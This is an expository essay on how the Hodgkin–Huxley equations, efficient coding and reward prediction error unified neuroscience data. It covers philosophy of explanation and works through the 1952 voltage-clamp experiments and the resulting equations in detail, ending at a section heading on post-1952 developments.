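# Theories that unified neuroscience data: Hodgkin–Huxley, reward prediction error and efficient coding, and whether interpretability has their equal

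## Neurons, spikes and what it means for a theory to unify data

For most of its history, neuroscience has gathered measurements much faster than it has found theories to organize them. Three theories stand out as exceptions. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that describe how a nerve fibre produces an electrical impulse. From the 1950s onwards, Horace Barlow developed the efficient coding hypothesis, which is that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural input as their limits allow. In the 1990s, several researchers proposed that cells releasing the chemical dopamine signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Each theory fits on a page and brought together measurements that had looked unrelated. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, is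 a much younger field that also has more measurements than its theories can organize, and it is an open question whether any of those theories has the same standing.

### Neurons and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialized for receiving and sending signals. Most neurons have a cell body, branches called dendrites where signals arrive, and one long fibre, the axon, along which signals leave. A thin membrane encloses the cell and separates two salt solutions, with more potassium inside and more sodium outside. Dissolved salts consist of ions, which carry electric charge, and their unequal concentrations set up a voltage across the membrane. At rest, the inside of a typical neuron is about 70 millivolts below the outside. Ions cross the membrane only through proteins that span it, and the membrane's conductance for an ion is how easily that ion crosses.

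If a small current raises the voltage slightly, the change spreads along the membrane, shrinks exponentially with distance and dies away. But if the voltage passes a threshold, usually between −55 and −50 millivolts, the sodium conductance rises and sodium flows in. Its positive charge raises the voltage further, which raises the sodium conductance further, and the voltage shoots up past zero. Then the sodium conductance falls, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops back, typically within a millisecond or two. This pulse is the action potential, or spike. It usually starts close to where the axon leaves the cell body. Each stretch of membrane that fires pushes the next stretch over its threshold, so the spike reaches the far end of the axon at full size. Spikes are also all-or-none, meaning that a stronger stimulus does not produce a larger spike.

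The axon ends at synapses, its junctions with other cells. At most synapses, an arriving spike makes the axon release a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a narrow gap and changes the conductance of the receiving cell's membrane, which moves that cell closer to its threshold or further from it. Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, though its effects are mostly slower and less direct than this.

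A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so it must convey information through how many it fires and when. The most common summary of this activity is the firing rate, which is the number of spikes divided by the length of the counting period. A neuron that fires 20 spikes in half a second has a rate of 40 per second. The rate omits the spikes' exact timing, which sometimes matters.

To count spikes, an experimenter places a fine electrode in or beside a cell and amplifies the signal. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) described the history of this technique in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian and his colleagues used amplifiers to record the minute voltage changes that accompany nerve signals. By the end of the 1930s, better amplifiers let physiologists record from single neurons, and with that came the idea of a receptive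 field, the pattern of stimulation to which a sensory neuron responds. Barlow's 1953 work on the frog impressed Marr most. One type of cell in the frog's retina fired most vigorously when Barlow moved something like a small black disc rapidly to and fro in front of it. Intact frogs shown the same disc turned towards it, jumped and snapped. Barlow suggested that the cells were "bug detectors" and that much of the machinery for a frog's feeding might be in the eye itself.

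### Three levels of explanation

Marr shared the excitement at first but lost it because, he wrote, by the 1970s the recordings had stopped producing discoveries of the same order, and none of the newer studies had shown what the visual cortex was for. He asked his readers to suppose that someone found the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. The discovery would show that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how the brain could build it from the outputs of other cells. Marr used programming as a practical test. If physiologists really understood how cells detect edges, they should be able to make a computer do it, but finding the cells had not enabled anyone to do so.

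Marr argued that a device that processes information needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he called computational theory, explains what the device does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. These rules don't define addition uniquely, though Marr thought it a theorem that they do. Taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices also obeys all four, and would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Theories at this level often depend on a claim that the goal and the constraints leave only one solution, so theorists need to check that claim.

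The middle level is the choice of representation and algorithm. The register might hold prices as decimal digits and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. With binary numbers, it would reach the same total by different steps. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure as a machine full of transistors, and Marr mentions a noughts-and-crosses player that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

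The levels constrain one another only loosely, so different phenomena call for explanations at different levels. Marr put action potentials and the workings of synapses at the physical level, where the Hodgkin–Huxley equations also belong. The dopamine theory sits mainly at the level of the algorithm. It takes from computer science the temporal-difference (TD) error, a kind of reward prediction error. A learner computes this error at each moment from the reward and the change in expected future reward, and uses it to correct its expectations. The theory also makes a physical claim about which cells carry the error. Efficient coding sits mainly at the level of the goal, but working out the best code for an eye requires knowing something about its noise and its supply of nerve fibres.

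Marr gave the top level priority. Trying to understand perception by studying only neurons, he wrote, is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers; the shape of a feather makes sense to someone who knows aerodynamics. He was less convinced by the top-level argument that Barlow favoured, because he thought economy and redundancy (the part of a signal that can be predicted from the rest) explained only "in a rather general way" why it might be useful for a brain to detect edges. A theory of the goal can therefore be right and still leave most things unexplained. An excellent theory of the membrane is also incomplete, since nobody could work out from it what the spikes are for.

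### Unification

Philosophers of science have tried to define what it means for a theory to unify facts. *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (Friedman, 1974) uses the kinetic theory of gases as its main example. If we assume that gases consist of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics, we can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argued that if the theory explained only this law, physicists would have replaced one unexplained fact with another. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law of diffusion and, within limits, the amounts of heat that different gases absorb as they warm. The same laws of mechanics also yield the orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth. In his view, understanding grows because people have to accept fewer independent facts without explanation.

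Counting facts turns out to be awkward. Anyone can write "and" between four laws and call the result one law. Friedman's remedy was to count a statement as one only if nobody can break it into parts that are acceptable independently of the whole, meaning that there are grounds for believing each part which are not already sufficient grounds for believing everything. Write |A| for the smallest number of such unbreakable statements equivalent to a set of laws A. A new law S then unifies A if

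|A ∪ {S}| < |A|,

that is, if adding S makes the total smaller. The laws of mechanics pass this test. Boyle's law joined to Graham's law by "and" fails it, since the pair still counts as two. Friedman admitted that he had nothing very illuminating to add about what independent acceptability is, and his version ran into technical trouble.

Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) counted patterns of argument instead of laws. His example comes from genetics. In the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia", the specific terms can be replaced with letters to give "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*", with instructions that *A* must name a gene variant and *P* a trait. (Homozygous means carrying two copies of the same gene variant.) An argument pattern is a sequence of such schematic sentences, together with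 the instructions for filling them in and a note of which sentences follow from which. Science advances understanding, Kitcher wrote, by "using the same patterns of derivation again and again". A set of patterns has more unifying power when scientists can derive more conclusions from it, when it contains fewer patterns, and when its patterns are more stringent, meaning that they demand more of any argument that fits them.

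Of Kitcher's three quantities, stringency matters most for neural data. An argument pattern with no restrictions fits every argument, so it unifies nothing. Similarly, a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit recordings from almost any neuron, so its success across a thousand neurons is no evidence that they have anything in common. Kitcher gave no formula for weighing the three quantities against each other, but he thought the comparison would usually be clear without one in real cases.

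A problem with treating explanation as nothing more than unification is that two facts can often be derived from each other when only one explains the other. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Kitcher's answer, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, is that scientists already derive the dimensions of things from how they originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern of derivation that starts from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose many, because many objects cast no shadow.

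Kitcher's answer works for flagpoles because objects do not always cast shadows. Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argued that Kitcher's theory cannot account in general for why explanation runs in only one direction. Newton's laws, for example, work equally well forwards and backwards in time. An astronomer can use the same laws and the same kinds of premise to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. The two patterns unify equally, yet most people would say that only the first explains. One could reply that the two do not differ at the level of fundamental physics, but Kitcher did not want that reply because he hoped to recover ordinary judgments about causes from unification alone. The objection looks sound, and it also applies to the brain. When two quantities rise and fall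 together, either can be neatly derived from the other, but this does not show which depends on which.

### Five questions for a theory

Unification is still worth having, so long as it does not stand alone. Five questions, put to each theory in turn, cover what it leaves out:

1. How many phenomena follow from how few assumptions?
2. Did the theorists fix the parameters on data other than the data they went on to predict?
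3. Did anyone predict a result before measuring it?
4. Does the theory survive intervention?
5. What result would count against it?

The first question comes from Kitcher's criterion, and the next two concern the difference between accommodation, fitting data already known, and prediction, stating a result in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that separates the two. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them back, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before anyone has tossed the coin, and the first 99 come out as written. Both now hold the same theory, supported by the same 99 facts. Nearly everyone would bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss, because calling 99 tosses correctly in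 advance, unlike reciting known results, is strong evidence of a reliable method.

Some philosophers have doubted that predicting data in advance counts for more than fitting it afterwards. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary, because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that reason supports it. Fitted data can also give good support. Suppose someone draws tickets from an urn many times, replacing each, and uses the proportion of black tickets drawn as the estimate for the whole urn. The draws support the estimate very well, even though it came from them, because there was already good reason to trust the model of the urn. Advance prediction therefore seems valuable as a sign that a theory was not forced to fit the data, and other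 signs can take its place.

This is why the source of the parameters is a separate question. Astronomers knew about the anomalous motion of Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, so Einstein's theory did not predict it in advance. But by the usual account he did not use the anomaly to build the theory, and philosophers call such evidence "use-novel". Evidence can support a neural theory in the same way if researchers set every parameter from one kind of experiment and then calculate the result of another, even if someone had already run that second experiment.

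Intervention solves the problem of the planets and the shadow. If you shine a lamp on the pole from another angle, its shadow changes but its height does not, so the height doesn't depend on the shadow. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on this idea, in which explanations give information that is useful for manipulation and control. To test a theory of the brain this way, experimenters force or block the quantity it treats as a cause and check whether the predicted effects follow.

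The last question comes from Karl Popper, who distrusted theories that could explain any conceivable observation, such as Freudian psychoanalysis, because their adherents could always adjust the explanation afterwards. He argued that a scientific theory must risk being refuted. He applied the same standard to assumptions added to rescue a theory from an awkward result, which he considered ad hoc if they could not be tested independently. Of the three theories, efficient coding is the most vulnerable to this criticism, because a theorist who finds a neuron that codes inefficiently can always propose another constraint under which its code is efficient. Such a proposal is legitimate when the constraint can be measured separately.

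## 1939 to 1952: the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the nerve impulse

### Bernstein's theory and the overshoot

In the 1930s the leading account of the nerve impulse was the physiologist Julius Bernstein's, published in 1902. Bernstein supposed that the resting membrane lets little besides potassium cross. Potassium is more concentrated inside the cell, so it leaks out until the inside is negative enough to hold back the rest. During an impulse, he thought, the membrane briefly breaks down and lets ions of every kind through. On this theory the voltage should go from its resting value to near zero and no further.

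Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis confirmed part of this in 1939. They measured the impedance of a squid's giant axon (its opposition to an alternating current) and found that it fell steeply during each spike. One square centimetre of membrane had a resistance of roughly 1,000 ohms at rest and about 25 ohms at the peak. The membrane clearly opened to ions, but Cole and Curtis could not tell from the measurement which ones.

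The prediction about the voltage failed the same summer. As Huxley (2002) recalled in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, he joined Hodgkin at the marine laboratory in Plymouth in early August 1939, and they pushed an electrode down the inside of a squid axon. The inside was about −45 millivolts at rest but reached about +40 at the peak of the spike. A membrane that merely broke down could not have made the inside so positive. Hodgkin and Huxley reported this "overshoot" in a short letter that offered no explanation. They left Plymouth on 30 August because war was obviously coming. Their full paper of 1945 gave four possible explanations, and Huxley wrote that all four were wrong.

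The lasting explanation was that the membrane becomes permeable to sodium in particular during a spike. Sodium flows in and makes the inside more positive, until the electrical force pushing sodium out balances the concentration difference pushing it in. The voltage at which they balance is called the equilibrium potential, which Hodgkin and Huxley guessed was about +60 millivolts for sodium. Ernest Overton had shown decades earlier that a spike requires sodium or lithium ions outside the cell and, according to *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation*, he was the first to suggest that the impulse is an exchange of sodium and potassium. Hodgkin resisted the idea at first. Sodium ions are larger than potassium ions when each is surrounded by water, and according to *From Bernstein's rheotome to Neher‐Sakmann's patch electrode. The action potential*, he found it hard to see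 how the larger ion could come to cross the membrane more easily.

Bombing had badly damaged the Plymouth laboratory, so the direct test had to wait until 1947. In *The Effect of Sodium Ions on the Electrical Activity*, Hodgkin and Katz (1949) reported that the squid axon had a resting voltage of about −50 millivolts and a spike about 100 millivolts high, so the inside again rose well above zero. When they lowered the sodium concentration outside the axon, the spike became smaller, roughly as expected if its peak follows the sodium equilibrium potential.

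### The voltage clamp

The sodium hypothesis specified an ion but not how the membrane's permeability depends on voltage and time. This is difficult to measure because voltage and permeability affect each other, and an experimenter who pushes the voltage just past threshold loses control of it within a millisecond or so.

The solution was to hold the voltage constant and measure the current needed to keep it there. Cole and George Marmont built the first apparatus to do this, the voltage clamp, and used it on squid axons. Hodgkin visited Cole's laboratory in the spring of 1948 and noticed a systematic delay at the start of the recorded currents that did not agree with Huxley's earlier simulations. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, he and Huxley suspected that slow electronics caused the delay. They ran their own first clamp experiments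 that summer with Bernard Katz.

The squid's giant axon made this possible because it is wide enough to take wires lengthwise. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon*, used axons 0.4 to 0.8 millimetres across. They wound two silver wires, each a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, around a glass capillary and slid it two or three centimetres down the axon. One wire recorded the voltage. An amplifier compared this with the voltage the experimenters had chosen and drove current through the other wire to cancel any difference. It could follow a change in the chosen voltage within about a millionth of a second. Separate wires kept the current from disturbing the voltage reading. Outside the axon, plastic partitions channelled the current from one stretch of membrane past a pair of electrodes, so the measured current came from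 a known area. The long wires kept the voltage uniform along that stretch, which prevented a spike from travelling along it.

Current can cross a membrane in two ways. It can change the charge stored on the two faces, as in a capacitor, or ions can carry it through. Hodgkin and colleagues wrote

I = C · dV/dt + I_ion,

where I is the total current through a square centimetre of membrane, C is the capacitance of that area, V is the voltage and t is time. While the clamp holds V constant, dV/dt is zero and the first term vanishes, so the measured current is all ionic. The charging current was a surge that was practically over within 50 millionths of a second, well before the interesting part of the record began.

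Hodgkin and colleagues then changed the membrane voltage in steps and measured the current. When they made the inside 65 millivolts more negative, a small, steady current flowed inwards. When they depolarized the membrane, making the inside 65 millivolts less negative, the current first flowed inwards, reaching about 0.6 milliamperes per square centimetre, and then reversed, reaching about 1.3 outwards. The inward current was odd because the same voltage change would drive current outwards through an ordinary resistor. If the clamp had not drained this inward current away, the current would have raised the voltage at about 750 volts per second, which is of the same order as the rise of a real spike.

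A plot of the early current against voltage also explains the threshold. In one axon, the early current was outward for depolarizations up to 12 millivolts, inward from there to 106, and outward again beyond. A depolarization of less than 12 millivolts therefore produces a current that reverses it, while a larger one produces a current that increases it until the voltage approaches 106 millivolts above rest. At exactly 12 millivolts the early current is zero and the voltage can stay where it is. Unclamped axons did sometimes pause at threshold before either firing or returning to rest. The curve is continuous, so an all-or-none spike does not require a membrane that switches abruptly between two states.

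### Separating sodium from potassium

Hodgkin and Huxley next had to find out which ions carried the two phases of current. In *Currents Carried by Sodium and Potassium Ions Through the Membrane* (1952), they replaced the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, an organic ion that has the same charge but cannot support a spike. When they then depolarized the membrane by 65 millivolts, the inward current disappeared and a small early hump of outward current appeared in its place. This is expected if the membrane still opens to sodium but the only sodium left is inside. The late outward current fell by only 15 to 20 per cent. Both changes reversed when they restored the sea water.

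Diluting the sodium instead of removing it gave a sharper test. For any concentration there should be one voltage at which the sodium current is zero, and the Nernst equation from physical chemistry gives its value:

E_Na = (RT/F) · ln([Na]out / [Na]in),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, F Faraday's constant and the brackets denote concentrations. RT/F is about 24 millivolts at the temperatures used. Cutting the outside sodium to 30 per cent should lower E_Na by 28.9 millivolts, and Hodgkin and Huxley measured a fall of 30. Cutting it to 10 per cent should lower it by about 55 or 56, and three measurements gave 55, 56 and 54. No adjustable constant enters this comparison, since the unknown concentration inside the axon cancels out. It is strong evidence that sodium carries the early current.

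The evidence for potassium was weaker at this point. Changing the potassium concentration outside the axon has little effect on an outward current, so Hodgkin and Huxley had no equivalent test. They relied on earlier evidence that potassium leaves the axon during the falling phase of a spike and on unpublished experiments with radioactive tracers in cuttlefish axons.

To split each record into its parts, they compared the total ionic current in sea water, I, with the current I′ at the same voltage in a low-sodium solution. They assumed that the potassium current is the same in both and that the sodium current keeps its time course but changes in size by some factor k. Then

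I = I_Na + I_K and I′ = k · I_Na + I_K,

and subtracting one equation from the other gives

I_Na = (I − I′)/(1 − k) and I_K = (I′ − kI)/(1 − k).

Hodgkin and Huxley found k by making a third assumption, that the potassium current has not begun to change in the first moments after the step. Any early difference between the two records must then come from sodium alone, and the ratio of the two initial changes is k. They said that only consistent results could justify their assumptions. The potassium curves had the same general shape at every voltage, but some of the sodium curves changed direction after two milliseconds for no good physical reason. They blamed small errors in the clamp and did not trust their sodium estimates at late times.

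Dividing each current by its driving force, the difference between the membrane voltage and that ion's equilibrium potential, gives a conductance. After a depolarization the sodium conductance rises quickly and then falls, even though the voltage stays where it is. The potassium conductance rises later, along an S-shaped curve, and stays up. Both depend on voltage very steeply. For small depolarizations, an extra 4 millivolts multiplied the peak sodium conductance by about 2.7, and 5 or 6 millivolts did the same for potassium. For large depolarizations, both levelled off at around 30 to 35 millisiemens per square centimetre. (A siemens is the conductance of something with a resistance of one ohm.)

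The fall in sodium conductance during a steady depolarization is called inactivation. In 1949 Hodgkin and Huxley were unsure whether it was real or an artefact. *The Dual Effect of Membrane Potential on Sodium Conductance* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) investigated inactivation separately, because earlier experiments had established that the conductance declines but left several important points about the decline unresolved.

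### The carrier hypothesis

All of this describes what the membrane does but not how. Hodgkin and Huxley had started with a mechanism in mind. Ions do not dissolve in fat, and a cell membrane is largely fat, so they supposed that each sodium ion crosses by combining with a fat-soluble carrier molecule. The carrier would have a negative charge, so the resting voltage would hold it at the outer face. Depolarization would free it to move, and because there is more sodium outside than inside, it would carry more in than out.

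Between 1946 and 1948, before they had any clamp records, Huxley used a hand-operated calculating machine to compute several spikes from versions of this idea, and some looked much like real ones. In the first group of calculations, the voltage returned to rest only when he included both inactivation of the sodium current and a lag in the potassium current. The calculations gave him some idea of what to look for in the clamp records. The three men published a version of the carrier theory in 1949, with a computed spike that Huxley later called a good imitation of a real one.

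The clamp records then ruled out this mechanism. If negative carriers move from the outer face of the membrane to the inner one, their movement is an outward electric current, which must come before any sodium gets in. In 1949 Hodgkin and Huxley had made this current negligible by assuming a few very fast carriers. But the records showed that the sodium current takes an appreciable time to reach its peak, so the carriers would have to be slower. More of them would then be needed to bring in the same sodium, and a large outward current should come first. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, found no sign of one big enough. They concluded that the detailed mechanism was wrong, but allowed that some other fat-soluble carrier might be involved. In 2002 Huxley drew the lesson that a simulation with plausible results is not evidence that the theory behind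 it is correct.

Hodgkin and Huxley kept their replacement deliberately vague. They proposed that charged particles in the membrane move when the voltage changes, and that sodium can pass where enough of them are in the right positions. In hindsight this is close to an ion channel, a protein pore that opens and closes. The steepness of the conductance curves indicates how much charge has to move. If a particle with z elementary charges can sit at either face of the membrane, the proportion at the inner face at first grows with voltage as exp(zV/25), with V in millivolts at room temperature. The conductance grew 2.7 times for every 4 millivolts, so z had to be about 6, which could mean one particle with six charges or six particles with one charge each. The particles' movement would itself be a current, and the voltage clamp did not detect one, so the particles had to be scarce, with many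 sodium ions crossing at each site.

### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the conductances from first principles, so they looked for equations that were accurate enough and simple enough to calculate with. The model treats a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit with four parallel branches. One is a capacitor. Another carries sodium and a third carries potassium, each through a resistance that varies with voltage and time. The last carries a small constant "leak" of chloride and other ions. Each ionic branch contains a battery whose voltage is the equilibrium potential of its ion.

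In the modern sign convention, which reverses the signs of the 1952 papers, V is the depolarization from rest in millivolts and outward current is positive. The total current through a square centimetre of membrane is then

I = C · dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_L (V − V_L).

G_K and G_Na are the membrane's maximum potassium and sodium conductances, G_L is the leak conductance, and V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which each current is zero. The gating variables n, m and h are dimensionless and range from 0 to 1. In the physical picture, n is the proportion of potassium-controlling particles in the open position, m is the proportion of particles in position to let sodium through, and h is the proportion of blocking particles that are out of the way, so inactivation is a fall in h.

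All three obey the same kind of first-order equation. For n it is

dn/dt = α_n (1 − n) − β_n n.

Particles that are not in position, a proportion 1 − n, move into position at the rate α_n, and those already there leave at the rate β_n. Both rates depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays constant, n approaches a steady value n∞ = α_n/(α_n + β_n) exponentially, with time constant τ_n = 1/(α_n + β_n).

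Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power to reproduce a delay in the potassium conductance. When they depolarized an axon, the conductance rose slowly at first, then faster, then levelled off. When they returned the axon to rest, the conductance began to fall at once. A single first-order variable could fit the end of the rise but not its beginning, which needed a third- or fourth-order equation. Raising a first-order variable to the fourth power reproduces both the delayed rise and the immediate fall with little extra mathematics. If n rises from zero as 1 − exp(−t/τ), then n⁴ hardly moves at first, because the product of four small fractions is tiny. If n falls as exp(−t/τ), then n⁴ falls as exp(−4t/τ), an exponential with no delay. Physically, the fourth power means that potassium crosses only where four particles are in position together. The real conductance had an even longer delay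 than the fourth power gives. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but Hodgkin and Huxley did not think the improvement worth the extra complication. They cubed m to reproduce the delay in the rise of the sodium conductance.

They fitted the rates one voltage at a time. In one axon, for example, a depolarization of 38 millivolts eventually raised the potassium conductance to 10.29 millisiemens per square centimetre, and they had put the maximum for that axon at 24.31. The fourth root of 10.29/24.31 is 0.806, so that is n∞. A time constant of 2.60 milliseconds gave the best fit to the rising curve. Then α_n = 0.806/2.60 = 0.310 per millisecond and β_n = 0.194/2.60 = 0.075. They did this for many voltages in several axons, adjusted everything to about 6 °C on the assumption that the rates triple for every 10 degrees, and drew smooth curves through the points. Sodium took more work,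 because two variables change at once, and some of the values for h came from the separate experiments on inactivation. The six curves, in units of 1 per millisecond, are:

α_n = 0.01 (10 − V) / (exp[(10 − V)/10] − 1), β_n = 0.125 exp(−V/80)

α_m = 0.1 (25 − V) / (exp[(25 − V)/10] − 1), β_m = 4 exp(−V/18)

α_h = 0.07 exp(−V/20), β_h = 1 / (exp[(30 − V)/10] + 1)

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these formulas to their measurements rather than deriving them from physics. They chose the form of α_n because it was among the simplest that fitted and because it resembles an existing equation for a charged particle in a constant electric field. They admitted that the resemblance is only partial, since the field theory requires a symmetry between α and β that the measured values lack.

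### A depolarization of 25 millivolts

The potassium equation is simple enough to work by hand. At rest, V = 0, so α_n = 0.1/(e − 1) = 0.058 and β_n = 0.125. The steady value of n is 0.058/(0.058 + 0.125), or about 0.32. The maximum potassium conductance is 36 millisiemens per square centimetre, so the resting conductance is 36 × 0.32⁴, or about 0.37.

If a clamp raises the voltage by 25 millivolts, the rate α_n more than triples, to 0.193, and β_n falls to 0.091. The steady value of n rises to 0.68, and the conductance eventually reaches 36 × 0.68⁴, or about 7.6. Much of the membrane's sensitivity to voltage comes from the exponent, since n has only slightly more than doubled while its fourth power has grown about twentyfold.

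The variable n takes a few milliseconds to approach its new value, because its time constant at this voltage is 3.5 milliseconds. After one millisecond, n has moved a quarter of the way, to 0.41, but the conductance has risen only to about 1.0, which is 9 per cent of the way from 0.37 to 7.6. If the clamp returns the voltage to rest after n has settled, the conductance drops from 7.6 to about 5.3 in the first millisecond, a third of the way back. The conductance therefore rises after a delay but falls immediately, as it did in the experiments.

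Without a clamp, the different speeds of the three variables produce the spike. At 50 millivolts of depolarization, the time constants from the equations are about 0.3 milliseconds for m, 1.1 for h and 2.1 for n. Sodium conductance therefore rises well before h and n change enough to oppose it, and the voltage shoots up. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and increases the potassium current, which brings the voltage back down. Potassium conductance is still high when the voltage reaches its resting value, so the voltage goes slightly below rest before it recovers.

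### Predicting the spike and its speed

The equations were based on measurements from axons that a clamp had kept from firing. Hodgkin and Huxley then calculated how the equations would behave without the clamp. In a patch of membrane that fires all at once, the net current is zero after the initial shock, so they only had to follow V, n, m and h forward in small time steps. At each step, some as short as a hundredth of a millisecond, they estimated the next voltage, looked up the rates, updated the gating variables, worked out the currents and corrected the voltage. According to the Physiological Society's *Hodgkin and Huxley's modelling of the action potential*, this took more than a million calculations on a hand-cranked machine, which is why three years passed between the last experiments and publication.

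A travelling spike is harder, because current also flows along the inside of the axon. For an axon of radius a whose interior has resistivity R, the membrane current must equal (a/2R) · ∂²V/∂x², where x is distance along the axon. Combined with the membrane equation, this is a partial differential equation, which nobody could practicably solve by hand. But a spike that moves at a steady speed θ has the same shape in space as in time, apart from scale, so that

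∂²V/∂x² = (1/θ²) · ∂²V/∂t²,

and an ordinary differential equation remains. The speed is unknown, however, and there is no way to solve for it directly. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a speed and calculated. If the guess was too high, the voltage ran off towards plus infinity, and if it was too low, towards minus infinity. They adjusted the guess and started again until the voltage came back to rest after the spike.

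Hodgkin and Huxley calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second for the spike in an axon at 18.5 °C with a radius of 0.238 millimetres, an interior resistivity of 35.4 ohm-centimetres and a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, all measured on that axon. The spike had actually travelled at 21.2 metres per second, so the calculated speed was about 11 per cent too low. The calculation used conductances that they had measured in other experiments, with no spike in progress.

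The calculated spike had nearly the right height, shape and duration at both 6 °C and 18.5 °C. This match alone is weak evidence for the 1952 equations, because the carrier theory had also produced a realistic spike in 1949. The variety of other behaviour the equations reproduced with the same constants is stronger evidence.

In the calculations at 6 °C, for example, the threshold for a spike was about 6 millivolts above rest, compared with about 8 in the experiments. Agreement was probably worse in warm axons, because the calculated threshold would have stayed much the same, while an axon at 23 °C had needed about 15 millivolts. That axon had been stored for five hours, so it may not have been typical.

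The total conductance of the membrane during a calculated spike peaked at 31 to 53 millisiemens per square centimetre, depending on the conditions, and Cole and Curtis's impedance measurements from 1939 gave about 40. In both the calculations and the measurements, the main rise in conductance began later than the rise in voltage, the two peaked at nearly the same time, and the conductance returned to its resting level only late in the dip that follows the spike.

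Axons also have a refractory period, a short time after each spike when a second one is difficult or impossible to start. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated the response to a jolt of 90 millivolts at various moments after a first spike. The earliest jolt produced hardly any response and later ones produced spikes of increasing height, in good agreement with records from a real axon. In the equations, this happens because h is low just after a spike, so less sodium conductance is available, and n is high, so potassium holds the voltage down. The refractory period ends as h and n return to their resting values.

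An axon can also fire when a current that has been making it more negative stops, which physiologists call an anode break response. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that a spike follows when the voltage is held 30 millivolts below rest for a long time and then released. While the voltage is low, n falls and h rises. Both take several milliseconds to readjust after the release, so when the voltage gets back to its resting value, there is less potassium current than usual and more sodium current. The net current is therefore inward, and the axon fires.

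Real axons also responded to a weak, steady current with a small, dying oscillation. For small disturbances the equations become linear, so Hodgkin and Huxley could solve them by standard methods. The calculated oscillation agreed well with that of one axon, but another axon's was faster and died away more slowly. They attributed the difference to variation between axons in the components of the resting conductance. The linear equations also explained why, as Cole had found, the membrane behaves as though it contained an inductance, the property of a coil of wire, although it contains nothing resembling a coil. A conductance that responds to voltage with a lag has the same effect. The inductance calculated from the equations was 0.39 henries for a square centimetre of membrane, and Cole and a colleague had measured 0.2.

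The equations also imply that if a current rises slowly enough, it will never trigger a spike, because sodium inactivation and the potassium conductance have time to increase and counteract it. Hodgkin and Huxley did not calculate or measure this effect.

These results are strong evidence for the equations because, according to Hodgkin and Huxley, the constants came entirely from the voltage clamp and were not adjusted to fit the spike. They added that such adjustment would have been extremely difficult, because in most cases they could not tell in advance how changing one equation would affect the solution. Most of the results were already known, including Cole and Curtis's measurements, the refractory period and the overshoot. They are use-novel evidence, meaning that they were known but not used to build the equations, and Mercury's orbit was the same kind of evidence for general relativity.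 Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned that the equations were an empirical description, and that equations of a quite different form might have done as well.

### Where the equations were wrong

The calculated spikes differed slightly from the real ones. Their peaks were too sharp, a small hump appeared low on the falling phase, and the fall ended too abruptly. After a brief shock, the calculated voltage also dropped back less than it did in a real axon.

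Hodgkin and Huxley traced most of this to two simplifications. They had treated the membrane as a perfect capacitor, which probably accounts for the missing drop. They had also used the fourth power of n, which gave too little delay in the potassium conductance, so potassium began to pull the voltage down too early. This would sharpen the peak and slightly lower it. The anode break spike tested this explanation. In that calculation n starts from an unusually low value, so the potassium conductance takes longer to rise. If the short delay was the cause, this spike should be taller and rounder than the others, and it was.

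The same fault probably explains why the equations gave too little sodium exchange during a spike, when ions cross the membrane in both directions. The calculated net gain of sodium and net loss of potassium at 18.5 °C agreed well with tracer measurements by Richard Keynes and a colleague, but the calculated exchange did not agree with Keynes's results from cuttlefish axons. Most sodium exchange happens near the peak of the spike, when the voltage is close to the sodium equilibrium potential. In the equations, potassium conductance rises too early, which keeps the voltage from getting as close to that potential as it should, or staying there as long. The anode break calculation gave a larger sodium exchange, as it should if this explanation is right.

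For potassium, the equations erred in the other direction, predicting too much exchange, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation. Most of that exchange occurs in the dip after the spike, when the voltage is near the potassium equilibrium potential and the conductance is still high. They suspected that the error was related to their finding that the equilibrium potential moved less than the Nernst equation predicts when they changed the potassium concentration outside the axon.

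## After 1952: ion channels, extensions and the dispute over whether the equations explain

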